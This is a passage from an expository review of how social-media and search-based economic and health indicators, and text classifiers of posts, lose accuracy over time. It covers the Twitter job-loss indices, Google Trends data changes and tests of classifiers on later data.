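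Even in 2008–2009, the tweets about the economy matched the survey worse on their own, although they should have matched it better if noise had hidden the signal. The correlation was 0.17 for news and politics and −0.23 for personal tweets, compared with 0.71 for advertisements and 0.42 for irrelevant tweets. Job advertisements may reflect a good economy, but the correlation for advertisements fell from 0.71 to −0.24 when Conrad and colleagues calculated sentiment with a different formula.

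They also considered whether people had started to write differently as Twitter became mainstream, which could have made the original word list obsolete. They tried two newer programs that score the tone of each tweet, TextBlob and Vader, which was built for social media. Neither restored the relationship in the later years.

The team then checked how much the original result depended on small decisions. The table shows the correlation with the survey in 2008–2009 for each way of scoring a day, where P is the number of tweets that day with a positive word, N is the number with a negative word and T is the number of all "jobs" tweets.

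| Daily score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| P / N (the original formula) | 0.65 |
| P / (P + N) | 0.48 |
| (P − N) / T | 0.00 |
| Average Vader score | 0.54 |
| Average TextBlob score | 0.18 |

The first two formulas rank the days in the same order, because both rise when P grows relative to N. They differ only in how far apart the days' scores are, and that alone lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.48. The choice of word list mattered less, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.66 for the three lists tested.

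The correlation also depended on timing. The original result used 30-day averages and compared tweets with the survey 50 days later. Conrad and colleagues varied the averaging period and the lag up to 100 days each, and the correlation tended to be highest when the averaging period was long and the tweets preceded the survey by about 100 days. They could think of no reason why Twitter users would be months ahead of everyone else.

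Correlation is also a poor guide for series like these, because two unrelated series that both happen to rise over two years will correlate strongly. The team calculated how often the tweets and the survey moved in the same direction from one period to the next, which should happen about half the time by chance. The share of matching changes was 0.47 for daily changes and 0.52 for weekly ones. For monthly changes it was 0.70 when each month began on the 1st, but 0.61 when it began on the 2nd. There were only 23 monthly changes, so 16 matched in the first case and 14 in the second. A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 23 tosses about once in 20 attempts, and at least 14 about once in five.

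Finally, Conrad and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each year with the original settings:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Gradual drift should have produced a decline, but there is none. The figure for 2010, in the middle of the supposedly good period, is close to zero. Conrad and colleagues concluded that the early relationship was probably a coincidence, and they applied this conclusion to some of their own earlier work.

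Their figures don't quite rule out a weak relationship. The seven yearly correlations average 0.30, or 0.22 with Vader. But the average is −0.01 with TextBlob, and a signal that depends this much on the choice of software cannot replace a survey.

If the relationship was a coincidence, refitting the model cannot restore it. A refit on 2011 alone would probably have given the tweets a new weight that looked convincing but was useless in 2012. The flu models had the same problem with basketball searches, except that in this case nobody had a good signal to fall back on.

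### Signals that may appear only in volatile times

A team that included some of the same researchers reached a more favourable conclusion. In *The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time*, Pasek, Yan and colleagues (2018) found, as they expected, that tweets reflected people's views of recent changes in the national economy more than their views of its current state or of their own finances. The match did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the population, but it varied a lot over time and seemed to appear when the economy was volatile.

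Some of Conrad and colleagues' figures fit the first of these findings. They compared tweets separately with a survey question about national business conditions and one about the respondent's own finances. The correlation with the national question was positive in every year, ranging from 0.07 to 0.84, while the correlation with the personal question fell to −0.36 in 2014. But tweets about news and politics matched the national question no better than other categories of tweets did, which is strange if the tweets expressed opinions about the economy.

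*Does High Frequency Social Media Data Improve Forecasts* reports that Twitter sentiment greatly improved forecasts of a consumer confidence index in data not used for fitting. The forecasting method gave less weight to older observations. Success in this kind of test is less likely to be a coincidence than a correlation over a period chosen in advance.

Refitting would be an awkward way to maintain a link that exists only in volatile times. During a calm period, a model fitted to a short moving window would come to give the tweets little or no weight, and that weight would recover only after the next crisis had begun.

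Searches for work may have a similar problem. *Forecasting Unemployment with Google Searches* (Tuhkuri, 2016) found that search data helped predict the US unemployment rate in the short term, but the improvements were modest and occurred only in some periods.

### The Michigan job loss index

Consumer confidence is an opinion, and people can tweet about jobs without expressing any opinion on the economy. Losing a job is a more definite event. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014) built an index from tweets that mention job loss. As ground truth, they used the number of new unemployment insurance claims, which the US government publishes every week.

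The team had 19.3 billion tweets, about a tenth of everything posted between July 2011 and early November 2013. They first looked for the phrases whose frequency best matched unemployment, but none of the top 100 had any plausible connection to it. With about a billion candidate phrases, they had the same problem with chance matches as Google's flu engineers. So they chose phrases by hand, such as "lost my job" and "laid off", and then read samples of the matching tweets. They dropped "lost work", for example, because it mostly came from people with computer problems.

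The index worked as follows:

1. For each of ten groups of phrases, count the tweets per million in each week.
2. Combine the ten series into one factor, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much as possible of their joint variation.
3. Fit a straight line that relates unemployment claims to this factor, using all the data since July 2011.
4. Put in the current week's factor to estimate claims before the official figure comes out.
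5. Repeat everything the next week with the new data.

In weeks when the government published its monthly jobs report, tweets containing "unemployment" rose from about 49 to 67 per million. These tweets were largely reactions to the news, so the team also subtracted the report's average effect.

In the test period, July 2012 to November 2013, the index explained 15 to 20 percent of the variance in the errors in professional economists' consensus forecast. It also avoided at least one error in the ground truth. In September 2013, California reported about 25,000 fewer claims in a week because of a holiday and a computer update, but the index did not fall.

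The University of Michigan team published the paper in March 2014 and posted a new estimate online every week. Conrad and colleagues report that the index and the official claims began to diverge in mid-2014 and had not returned to their earlier agreement when they wrote their article, which appeared online in 2019.

Weekly refitting did not prevent this, but the model may have adapted slowly because it kept all its old data. By mid-2014 it had about 150 weeks of history, so each new week made up less than 1 percent of the total. A moving window would have dropped the old pattern sooner. Antenucci and colleagues had tried a one-year window and found similar results, but they tested it before the break, when old and new data still agreed and the choice of window made little difference.

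Nobody has established why the two series diverged. Twitter's users may have changed, or they may have found new ways to mention a lost job. The index is a rate per million tweets, so it would also fall if people posted more about other things. Advertising can also distort it. In December 2012, mentions of "pink slip", a US expression for a dismissal notice, spiked, and the team suspected that a shoe company's "Pink Slip" advertising campaign was the cause. They could spot this because the other phrases did not spike with it.

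The divergence between two published series shows roughly when the break happened, but little else. To find the cause, an analyst would have to examine the individual phrases in the index, the mix of users and the total number of tweets, and would also need a second index that differed in only one respect.

### JoblessBERT

The closest thing to such a comparison came from a later model of the same outcome. In *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) used tweets by 31.5 million US users to compare two ways of finding people who had lost their jobs. One was a list of 75 phrases modelled on the Michigan index. The other was JoblessBERT, a language model trained on 8,838 hand-labelled tweets. The researchers selected these tweets in rounds, each time choosing examples that the current version of the model could not classify confidently.

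About 93 percent of the tweets that each method selected were genuine. But the phrases found only 29 percent of the relevant tweets in a test sample, while JoblessBERT found 77 percent. It recognised misspellings and slang, such as "needa job", that a list of phrases would be unlikely to include. It also found nearly 13 times as many unemployed users as the phrases did.

For each day, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of active users who had mentioned being unemployed in the past week. They then reweighted the users to match the US population by age, gender and state. This corrects for population drift in these traits as well as for the original imbalance, since the weights would change with the mix of users.

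The baseline model predicted unemployment claims from past claims and the economists' consensus forecast. Averaged over the two weeks before each official release, adding the phrase index reduced the RMSE by 28.5 percent, and adding the JoblessBERT index reduced it by 54.3 percent. Without reweighting to correct for the mix of users, the reductions were 29.1 and 38.6 percent, so the correction substantially improved the JoblessBERT results but didn't help the phrase index.

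The most extreme test came in the week ending 21 March 2020, when claims rose to 2.9 million at the start of the pandemic. Two days before the week ended, the baseline model predicted 327,000 claims. With the phrase index it predicted 2.32 million, and with JoblessBERT it predicted 2.66 million.

Phrases of the same type were still informative six years after the Michigan index failed, so it did not fail simply because people had stopped tweeting that they had lost their jobs. But the later phrase index has more phrases and counts users instead of tweets, so a few accounts that post constantly can't distort it as easily. The test period, 2020 to 2022, also included the largest jump in claims on record. By Pasek and colleagues' argument, a tweet-based signal should do best during such a jump. JoblessBERT was indeed most accurate in 2020, although it also beat the alternatives in 2021 and 2022.

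Lee and colleagues fitted their forecasting equation to data from 2016 to 2019 and tested it on the next three years. The equation was estimated in ordinary times but remained useful in a crisis. This shows that platform models don't always decay quickly, though a version refitted every week might have done better.

Other studies have also found lasting links between Twitter and the labour market. In *280 Characters to Employment*, Sobol, Tonneau and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of the same researchers, built an index of job vacancies for 2015 to 2022 that correlated strongly with official statistics. In *Measuring job loss during the pandemic recession in real time*, Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues also used a neural network to identify tweets about job loss. Their indicator tracked job loss well in the pandemic recession, when unemployment claims were an imperfect measure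 of it.

Recalibration assumes that the ground truth is right. In May 2020, Connecticut's reported unemployment claims rose from 36,148 to 298,680 in one week, and a week later the state corrected the second figure to about 30,000. JoblessBERT's index showed no such jump. A model that refitted automatically to the first report would have been fitted to an error, so a large disagreement between a model and the official data is sometimes a reason to check the data before refitting.

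### Google Trends as a changing instrument

Most researchers who use searches depend on Google Trends, which provides only an index, whereas Twitter researchers can read the messages they count. Google takes a sample of searches and divides the number that contain a given term by the total for the same place and time. It then scales the results so that the highest value in the chosen period is 100. If too few people searched for the term, Google reports 0, even if some did.

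Sampling makes the counts for rare terms noisy. Random variation typically changes a count of 10,000 searches by about 1 percent, and a count of 25 by about 20 percent. Google draws a new sample each day, so two researchers who request the same series on different days can get different numbers.

Google has also changed how it collects these data. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, by Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, lists a 2011 improvement to how Google assigned searches to places and improvements to its data collection in 2016 and 2022. Google marks changes on its charts but gives no details. Hölzl and colleagues emailed the company to ask about the sampling procedure and received no reply.

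They could not tell whether such a change affects only later searches or the whole series back to 2004. This matters to anyone who maintains a model. If only new data change, the series breaks at a known date, and the analyst can refit the model once enough data have arrived. If Google also recalculates the past, the numbers the model learned from no longer exist, and refitting it on a fresh download may give different weights even for the same weeks.

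Some evidence supports the second possibility. For *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), Djorno, Santillana and Yang repeatedly downloaded series on flu-related searches. The number of zeros in their dataset rose by 40 percent at the start of 2024. For the term "nasal congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros more than doubled between downloads made in February and April. Two extra months could not have done this to a series covering many years, so Google must have changed values for earlier weeks too. The zeros stayed at the higher level. Djorno and colleagues suspected another update to Google's algorithm, but the company had not announced one.

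Few researchers guard against these problems. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends up to 2021, and the large majority did not check whether their results held for a different sample.

### Cleaning the search data before the refit

Djorno and colleagues developed a way to repair the search data before they enter a model. It has three stages.

The first deals with zeros. The researchers drop terms that are zero more than 99 percent of the time and keep terms with few zeros as they are. They then group the rest by how closely their volumes rise and fall together. The distance between two terms is

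d = 1 − r,

where r is the correlation between their series. Starting with each term on its own, the method repeatedly merges the groups that fit together best. This resembles the grouping in ARGO-C, but here the researchers go back to Google and request the combined volume of each group, using the "+" sign to mean "or".

That extra request recovers searches that Google had hidden. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were zero in 96, 63 and 86 percent of weeks. The sum of the three series was still zero in 60 percent of weeks, because Google had already removed the low values. When Google combined the searches first, more weeks passed its privacy threshold and the share of zeros fell to 40 percent. Across all locations, the method combined 8,841 sparse series into 341 groups.

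The second stage reduces noise by drawing a smooth curve f through the observed values x. The curve minimises

Σ (x_t − f_t)² + λ ∫ (f″)² dt.

The first part penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends, so a larger λ gives a smoother curve. If λ is too large, the curve flattens the epidemic peaks that the model needs. Djorno and colleagues choose λ for each series by testing how well the curve predicts the next value in older data.

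They also smooth each week using only that week and earlier ones. Many studies smooth the whole series at once, which lets future data leak into past values and makes a model look more accurate in a retrospective test than it could be in real use.

The third stage removes long-term trends, which may come from changes in vocabulary or in Google's methods. The researchers use a statistical test to decide whether to leave a series uncorrected, subtract a straight line or a curve from it, or convert it into week-to-week changes. They estimate these trends only from the training data. This is cautious, but the correction can go wrong if a trend changes later, as they found in a few series.

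To see whether the cleaning helped, they forecast flu hospital admissions one week ahead with the model

Δy_t = μ + φ Δy_{t−1} + θ ε_{t−1} + Σ β_k x_{k,t} + ε_t,

where Δy_t is the change in admissions since the previous week, ε is the error and the x's are search series. They compared cleaned search data, raw search data and no search data at all. They refitted all three versions every week on the latest 104 weeks.

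The forecasts were less accurate with raw search data than with no search data. Cleaned data improved accuracy by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent at the state level. The researchers compare models by mean squared error, which makes differences look larger than the absolute error used in many of the flu studies.

All three versions were refit weekly, so the comparison shows that refitting could not make up for the flaws in the raw data. Refitting changes the weight on a series but cannot recover searches that Google replaced with zeros. The model was also probably more sensitive to noise because it lacked ARGO's L1 penalty, so ARGO itself might have been more accurate with the raw series.

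The test was retrospective, and the comparison was imperfect because the researchers used different cut-offs to select search terms from the raw and cleaned datasets. Still, it is good evidence that a platform signal can seem to have lost its value when part of the problem is how the provider reports it. Cleaning the data redesigns the model's inputs, and the model is then refitted in the ordinary way.

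### AI answers in search

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results, and offers a chat-style search called AI Mode. Both can change what a search count means. For example, a person who reads a summary of flu symptoms may not need a second search, while someone else may ask several follow-up questions.

These systems also run searches of their own. Google states in its help pages that Trends filters out internal searches made by AI Overviews and AI Mode. Without this filter, one worried person could appear in the data as several searches. But Google deliberately leaves some automated searches and spam in Trends, because removing them would show the people responsible that Google had detected them.

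A shift towards longer questions would not necessarily harm a model, because Trends counts any query that contains a term's words. "How long does a cough last after flu" still counts towards "cough". The greater risk is that people describe their symptoms in words the model does not track, or ask a chatbot outside Google instead.

A change in the total number of searches could also matter, because the index is a share of all searches. Suppose that 2,000 out of 1,000,000 searches are about flu, or 0.20 percent. If AI features lead people to make 250,000 more searches about other subjects, the share falls to 0.16 percent with no change in illness. A refit could correct this if the new level were stable. It would work less well if the effect differed between terms and kept changing as Google extended the features.

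These are possible mechanisms, but a change in how people search does not necessarily reduce forecast accuracy. Djorno and colleagues measured how forecasts responded to poor search data, but did not separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of sampling, zeros and other updates, so a loss of accuracy caused by AI answers has not been shown. A test would need to compare the same model's errors over time in similar places or groups of users with and without these features.

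### When the data disappear

Recalibration of any kind requires new inputs, and platforms can stop supplying them. Conrad and colleagues got their tweets from Topsy, a search service that Apple bought and later shut down. In 2019, Google closed Google Correlate, the tool that supplied ARGO's search terms. To get new terms, Djorno and colleagues had to build a list from the related searches that Google Trends suggests.

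Twitter restricted access much more tightly in 2023, after a change of owner. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this limits anyone's ability to run their method in real time. Moderation and the mix of users also changed, so a team that regained access would have to test the old equation on new data before relying on it.

Lee and colleagues suggest using their method on other platforms, such as Bluesky or TikTok, and hope that the European Union's Digital Services Act will give researchers more access. Moving to another platform would require a redesign, because people may announce a lost job there in different words, or not at all. The classifier would need new labelled examples, and the team would need posts and official claims from the same weeks, over a long enough period to estimate how the two are related.

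## Tests on later data: classifiers of social media text

With an archive of labelled posts, researchers can train a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories, on posts from one period and test it on posts from later ones. They can then repeat the test with other starting dates, other models or more training data. This is closer to an experiment than studying the Michigan job loss index, whose single failure in 2014 can't be rerun with a different model to find the cause.

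### How a time-split test works

Most tests of classifiers use a random split, in which researchers shuffle all their labelled posts, train on most of them and test on the rest. The test posts then come from the same weeks as the training posts and often mention the same events in the same words. A model in real use has to classify posts written after its training data, so a random split can overstate how accurate it will be.

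Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*, measured how much better a model classifies later tweets when its training data includes tweets from the same period. Their largest dataset has about 22,000 tweets from the 17 days around Hurricane Sandy's arrival in New York in 2012, each labelled as relevant to the storm or not. They split the period into two halves and set aside half of the later tweets as a test set. They trained one model only on tweets from the first half, and another on the same number of tweets drawn from both halves, excluding the test set. Both were versions of BERT, a language model trained on a large body of general text before it is trained on labelled examples.

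They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of posts in the category that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The model trained only on earlier tweets scored 81.2 out of 100 and the one trained on the mixture scored 87.7, a gap of 6.5 points. In two collections of smaller datasets, covering 26 and 19 crises, the average gaps were 4.4 and 4.1 points. The two models differed only in the dates of their training data, so the gaps measure how much a random split would have inflated the model's score.

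It does not follow that the first model got worse during those 17 days. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separate two effects that are easy to confuse. Write M(i, j) for the score on data from year j of a model trained on data from year i. Then, for example,

deterioration = M(2014, 2019) − M(2014, 2015)

adaptation = M(2018, 2019) − M(2014, 2019).

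Deterioration measures how the performance of one fixed model changes over time, and a negative number means that it got worse. Adaptation compares models trained on older and newer data using the same test data, so a positive number means that the newer training data helped. The Sandy result measures adaptation.

A model can score higher on later data and still do worse there than a model trained more recently. Agarwal and Nenkova trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The model trained on tweets from 2014 scored 67.5 on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The model trained on tweets from 2018 scored 80.0 on the 2019 tweets. The 2019 tweets must have been easier, because every version of RoBERTa scored between 77.8 and 80.0 on them and no more than 69.3 on those from 2018.

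A fixed model's score therefore depends on how difficult the test data is, as well as on the model's age. Platforms can change that difficulty. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and Agarwal and Nenkova point out that tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones. They recommend testing on several later periods, since any one period may be unusual.

### Vaccine tweets from 2017 to 2020

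Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, followed this approach through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccines between July 2017 and October 2020. Annotators, mostly paid crowd workers, read a random sample and judged each author's attitude to vaccines. This gave 11,893 labelled tweets, of which 46 percent were positive, 36 percent neutral and 18 percent negative.

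The experiment worked as follows:

1. Divide the labelled tweets into 13 bins of 90 days.
2. From each bin, draw 400 tweets for training and 150 for testing.
3. Train a model on four consecutive bins, which makes 1,600 tweets from 360 days.
4. Test it on the last bin of its training window and on every later bin.
5. Move the window forward by one bin and train the next model.
6. Repeat everything 50 times with different random draws.

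All the models had the same amount of training data, so the newer ones did not benefit from larger training sets. Müller and Salathé ran the experiment with BERT and with FastText, a much simpler model that depends more on its labelled examples.

The oldest FastText model lost 5 to 10 percent of its initial score fairly quickly. By autumn 2019 it had returned to its initial score, and some of the other models scored about 5 percent higher than when they were new. Then, in early 2020, performance dropped to about 20 percent below the starting level. Most of the three-year decline happened within ten months. Results from an experiment ending in autumn 2019 would have suggested that the model hardly needed updating.

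BERT scored higher throughout but lost a similar percentage. FastText models trained on only 400 tweets showed hardly any decay because they started with little accuracy to lose.

The losses were concentrated in anti-vaccine tweets. To see why, Müller and Salathé used a copy of BERT that had not been trained on their labels to represent each tweet's content as a list of numbers, then compared the averages for different periods. Tweets from February 2019 to February 2020 were similar to each other but differed from those from 2018 and mid-2020, which matches the timing of the decay. Neutral and negative tweets accounted for most of the change, so people who opposed vaccines seem to have changed subjects faster than people who supported them.

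Another possible reason for the drop in 2020 is that the model never learned negative tweets well, since they were the smallest class, with roughly 300 examples in a typical training set. But the classes became more balanced over time, which should have made negative tweets easier to score well on by 2020.

Müller and Salathé then looked at the effect on a published trend. They left one model, trained in August 2018, unchanged for two years and retrained another every 90 days. Both models classified the new tweets, and the sentiment index for each week was the average of the labels, with 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative.

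The retrained FastText model showed sentiment falling from mid-2019 and falling further in 2020. The old model missed this decline, showing a slight rise until 2019 and then no change. By the end, its sentiment estimate was 0.3 points higher than the retrained model's. This is a large gap, equivalent to rating a net 30 percent of all tweets one step higher, for example as neutral instead of negative.

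The 0.3 points are the gap between the old model and the retrained one, though, which was not very accurate either. FastText's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three classes, was about 0.5 out of 1 even when newly trained. With BERT, the old model showed the first drop in 2019 and diverged from the retrained one only afterwards, by less than with FastText. The retrained versions of both models showed a decline, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

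An earlier study of Italian tweets about vaccines, which Müller and Salathé discuss, found little benefit from retraining. But it covered only September 2016 to January 2017, and each retraining added 60 new labelled tweets, so it could easily have missed an effect.

### Faster and slower decay

Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, removed a common source of drift, changes in who is sampled, by following the same people. They collected tweets from 2011 to 2015 by 554 Americans whose age and gender were known from a survey, and trained models to predict both from a year's tweets. Gender predictions were about 7 to 12 percent less accurate on other years than on the training year. The age models tended to overestimate age on later tweets, especially for users born between 1992 and 1997.

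Language habits had changed between 2011 and 2015. Tweets about sleep and tiredness were a sign of an older user in 2011 but of a younger one by 2015, so a 20-year-old's complaint of being tired in 2015 would have raised the 2011 model's estimate of their age. The users were also four years older, and some of their favourite subjects had moved with them into an older age group. Population drift in Salganik's sense cannot explain the loss of accuracy, because no newcomers had joined the sample.

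Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) measured the change in language directly in *TimeLMs*. They trained a version of RoBERTa on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones. They tested each version by hiding the words of a tweet one at a time and checking how much probability the model gave to the right word. The resulting measure, pseudo-perplexity, is lower for a better model. The version from early 2020 scored 4.52 on tweets from that quarter and 5.14 on tweets from the end of 2021, 13.7 percent worse. The newest version scored 4.46 on the tweets from the end of 2021.

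This is good evidence that the language of Twitter changed steadily, but a classifier may not depend on the words that changed. Agarwal and Nenkova cite work by Röttger and Pierrehumbert in which even large changes in perplexity could accompany small changes in classification. Updating the language model also does not remove the need for recent labels. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Luu and colleagues tested eight tasks and found that further training on recent unlabelled text recovered only part of the loss from outdated data.

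*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of sentiment models fell by up to 23.4 percent on posts about COVID-19 and up to 15.6 percent on posts about an election.

The steepest decline in this group comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) trained BERT to predict which new questions would attract many views. They trained it on questions from late April to late July 2024, using the 40 percent with the most views as positive examples and the 40 percent with the fewest as negative ones, and then tested it every week for a year.

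The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random popular question above a random unpopular one, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Random guessing gives 0.5, so by the end the model was somewhat more likely to rank the unpopular question higher. If unfamiliar words had been the only problem, the AUC should have settled near 0.5. The lower score suggests that some features that once predicted popularity had come to predict unpopularity, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

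Fono and colleagues also retrained a copy of the model every 13 weeks on all the data up to that point. Its AUC mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, with peaks of about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. Retraining clearly helped, although the retrained model had more data as well as newer data. By the last retraining, it had learned from about a year of questions, compared with three months for the fixed model. The quick fall after each peak also suggests that these forums change a lot within a quarter.

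By contrast, a fake news classifier lost little performance over time. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on news stories that spread on Twitter between 2013 and 2018 and that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. One version classified a story using all the tweets that linked to it, and its performance declined only slightly after 180 days. Another classified a single tweet and its retweets, and its performance fell by only 4 percent after 260 days.

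This result is encouraging but imprecise. The test windows for the first version held 73 links on average, and about one story in six was false, so each window had only about a dozen false stories. Random variation could hide a moderate decline in samples this small.

### Why some classifiers last longer

The age of the training data explains little of the loss in accuracy. A gap of 6.5 points appeared in hurricane data spanning only seventeen days, while a fake news detector performed nearly as well after six months. The vaccine models were as accurate in autumn 2019 as when they were new, then failed within months when the pandemic began.

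It is more useful to ask which inputs the model depends on. Monti and colleagues removed groups of inputs one by one and found that user profiles and the pattern of spreading were enough for an AUC of nearly 0.90. Removing the text improved the results for single tweets and their retweets, so that version uses no text. Users who shared false stories also tended to follow each other, and such communities probably change more slowly than the news. The Stack Exchange model, by contrast, had to predict what would interest people that week from the wording of a question alone. Several of the most viewed questions of May 2025 were about connecting programs to new AI tools, a subject on which a model from July 2024 would have had few examples.

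The effect of a model's age on its accuracy depends on the task, even when all the inputs are text. The table gives some of Agarwal and Nenkova's F1 scores. In each row, the old model was trained on the first period of the dataset and the new one on the second-to-last. The "labelled data only" model starts with random numbers for each word, so everything it has learned comes from the training examples.

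| Task | Type of model | Old model, first test | Old model, last test | New model, last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | Labelled data only | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | Labelled data only | 41.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of New York Times articles, 1987–2004 | Labelled data only | 59.7 | 48.0 | 68.6 |
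| | RoBERTa | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

RoBERTa's performance deteriorated over time on newspaper sections but not on reviews. A plausible reason is that the people and events in the business or sports pages change constantly, while a phrase like "broke after a week" remains a complaint. Newer training data helped in every row of the table.

Pre-training on general text made a large difference too. The model without it lost half its score on names in tweets, while RoBERTa improved. Better pre-training can also raise the score more than newer labels do. On the 2019 tweets, a model using GloVe, an older and simpler set of pre-trained word representations, scored 54.1 with labels from 2014 and 63.0 with labels from 2018. RoBERTa scored 77.8 with the 2014 labels.

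The vaccine tweets fit this pattern less well, because BERT's percentage loss on them was as large as FastText's. This is probably because BERT dates from 2018, and as Loureiro and colleagues note, the original versions of BERT and RoBERTa contain nothing about COVID-19. In Agarwal and Nenkova's tests, RoBERTa's general training text ran to about 2019, so it already covered the years of the "later" data. They doubt that this overlap matters much, because GloVe did not deteriorate on reviews from 2016 to 2018, which were written after its training text was collected, while RoBERTa deteriorated on newspaper articles from years that its training text covered. But none of their test periods included a change as sudden as the pandemic, which brought new words for a new disease and its new vaccines.

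### When the labels and the mix of classes change

All these tests treat the labels as fixed, but people's judgements of posts can also shift. Müller and Salathé measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.37 to almost 0.45, then fell to 0.36 by mid-2020. The scores of newly trained models rose and fell at about the same times. If people disagree about whether a tweet is against vaccines, a model cannot reliably match the majority label, and retraining it on more such tweets will not help much.

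Automatic labels have similar problems. Fono and colleagues adjusted view counts to compare questions from different weeks. But in the examples they print from the top and bottom 5 percent by views, all ten heavily viewed questions date from May 2025 and all ten rarely viewed ones from September 2024. The adjustment may not have removed every difference between periods. If it didn't, some of the model's apparent decay came from a change in what counted as popular.

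Test scores are also a poor guide to the error in a published trend. Suppose that a monitor tracks the share of posts that oppose vaccines. If the true share is s, the model finds a fraction r of these posts, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, then

measured share = r × s + f × (1 − s).

With r = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a true rise from 20 to 40 percent appears as a rise from 18 to 26 percent. The chart shows less than half of the increase even though the model has not drifted. If the posts also change so that r falls to 0.4, the second figure becomes 22 percent and the chart shows only a fifth of the increase.

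Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a model scores 1,000 tweets as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive). If it calls 50 negative tweets neutral and 50 neutral tweets negative, it makes 100 mistakes, but the average sentiment is still correct. If it instead calls 100 negative tweets positive, its accuracy is the same, but the average is too high by 0.2.

An analyst who knows r and f can turn the formula around and correct the share without touching the classifier:

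s = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f).

This form of rescaling works only with current values of r and f, so someone has to keep labelling samples of new posts. When r and f are close, small errors in either make the corrected figure very unreliable.

### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify posts from a written instruction. This seems to avoid the loss of accuracy on later data, because it requires no labelled training examples that could go out of date.

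Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested how well 20 existing models identified hateful Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, even though its training data ran until October 2023. The researchers suggest that models rely on older meanings of words, which appear more often in their training data. "Gammon", for instance, used to mean only ham but is now also a British political insult.

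Their published scores point to a different explanation. One of the small models, FLAN-T5-small, never identified a hateful post correctly, and its scores on the other posts are about what a model would get by calling everything harmless. From this one can work out the mix of posts. About half were hateful in 2017, but only about 29 percent in 2022. Together with GPT-4o's scores for the two classes, this gives its approximate error rates:

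| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts in the sample | 50% | 29% |
| GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Hateful posts that it found | 80% | 81% |
| Other posts that it wrongly flagged | 30% | 36% |

GPT-4o found the same proportion of the hateful posts in both years. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a model flags, which lowers precision and therefore F1. With its 2017 error rates and the 2022 mix of posts, GPT-4o would have had an F1 of about 0.63. Most of the fall therefore came from label shift, and only the increase in the false alarm rate is a sign that the model had become less suited to the posts.

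New words did change some classifications in a second experiment. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that left the meaning the same. The replacement changed GPT-4o's classification in 9 percent of cases, its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo's in 15 percent, and that of Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting abusive comments, in only 3 percent.

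Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, compared a model that works from instructions with models trained for the task. They labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022 as hateful or not. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Test year | GPT-5, no training | LLaMA 3, trained mainly on 2020–2022 | LLaMA 3, trained on all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
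| 2015 | 50.6 | 65.2 | 77.3 |
| 2017 | 57.7 | 69.2 | 80.6 |
| 2019 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| 2022 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 90.3 |

GPT-5 was as good as the trained models in 2022 but far behind in the middle years. The recent model in the second column scored lower on 2013 tweets than on 2022 tweets, but most of that difference is unrelated to the age of its training data, because the model in the last column had training data from 2013 and still scored only 64.0 on that year. Bokaei and colleagues found a more varied vocabulary in the early tweets. Hateful tweets were also rarer then, which lowers F1 for the reason just described.

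The test also runs backwards, from recent training data to older posts, whereas a deployed model has to go forwards. Going forwards is probably harder. For Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, the researchers trained a separate small language model on web text from each year and tested it on all the others. To allow for years that are simply harder to predict, they subtracted the error of the model trained on the test year itself:

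excess error = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

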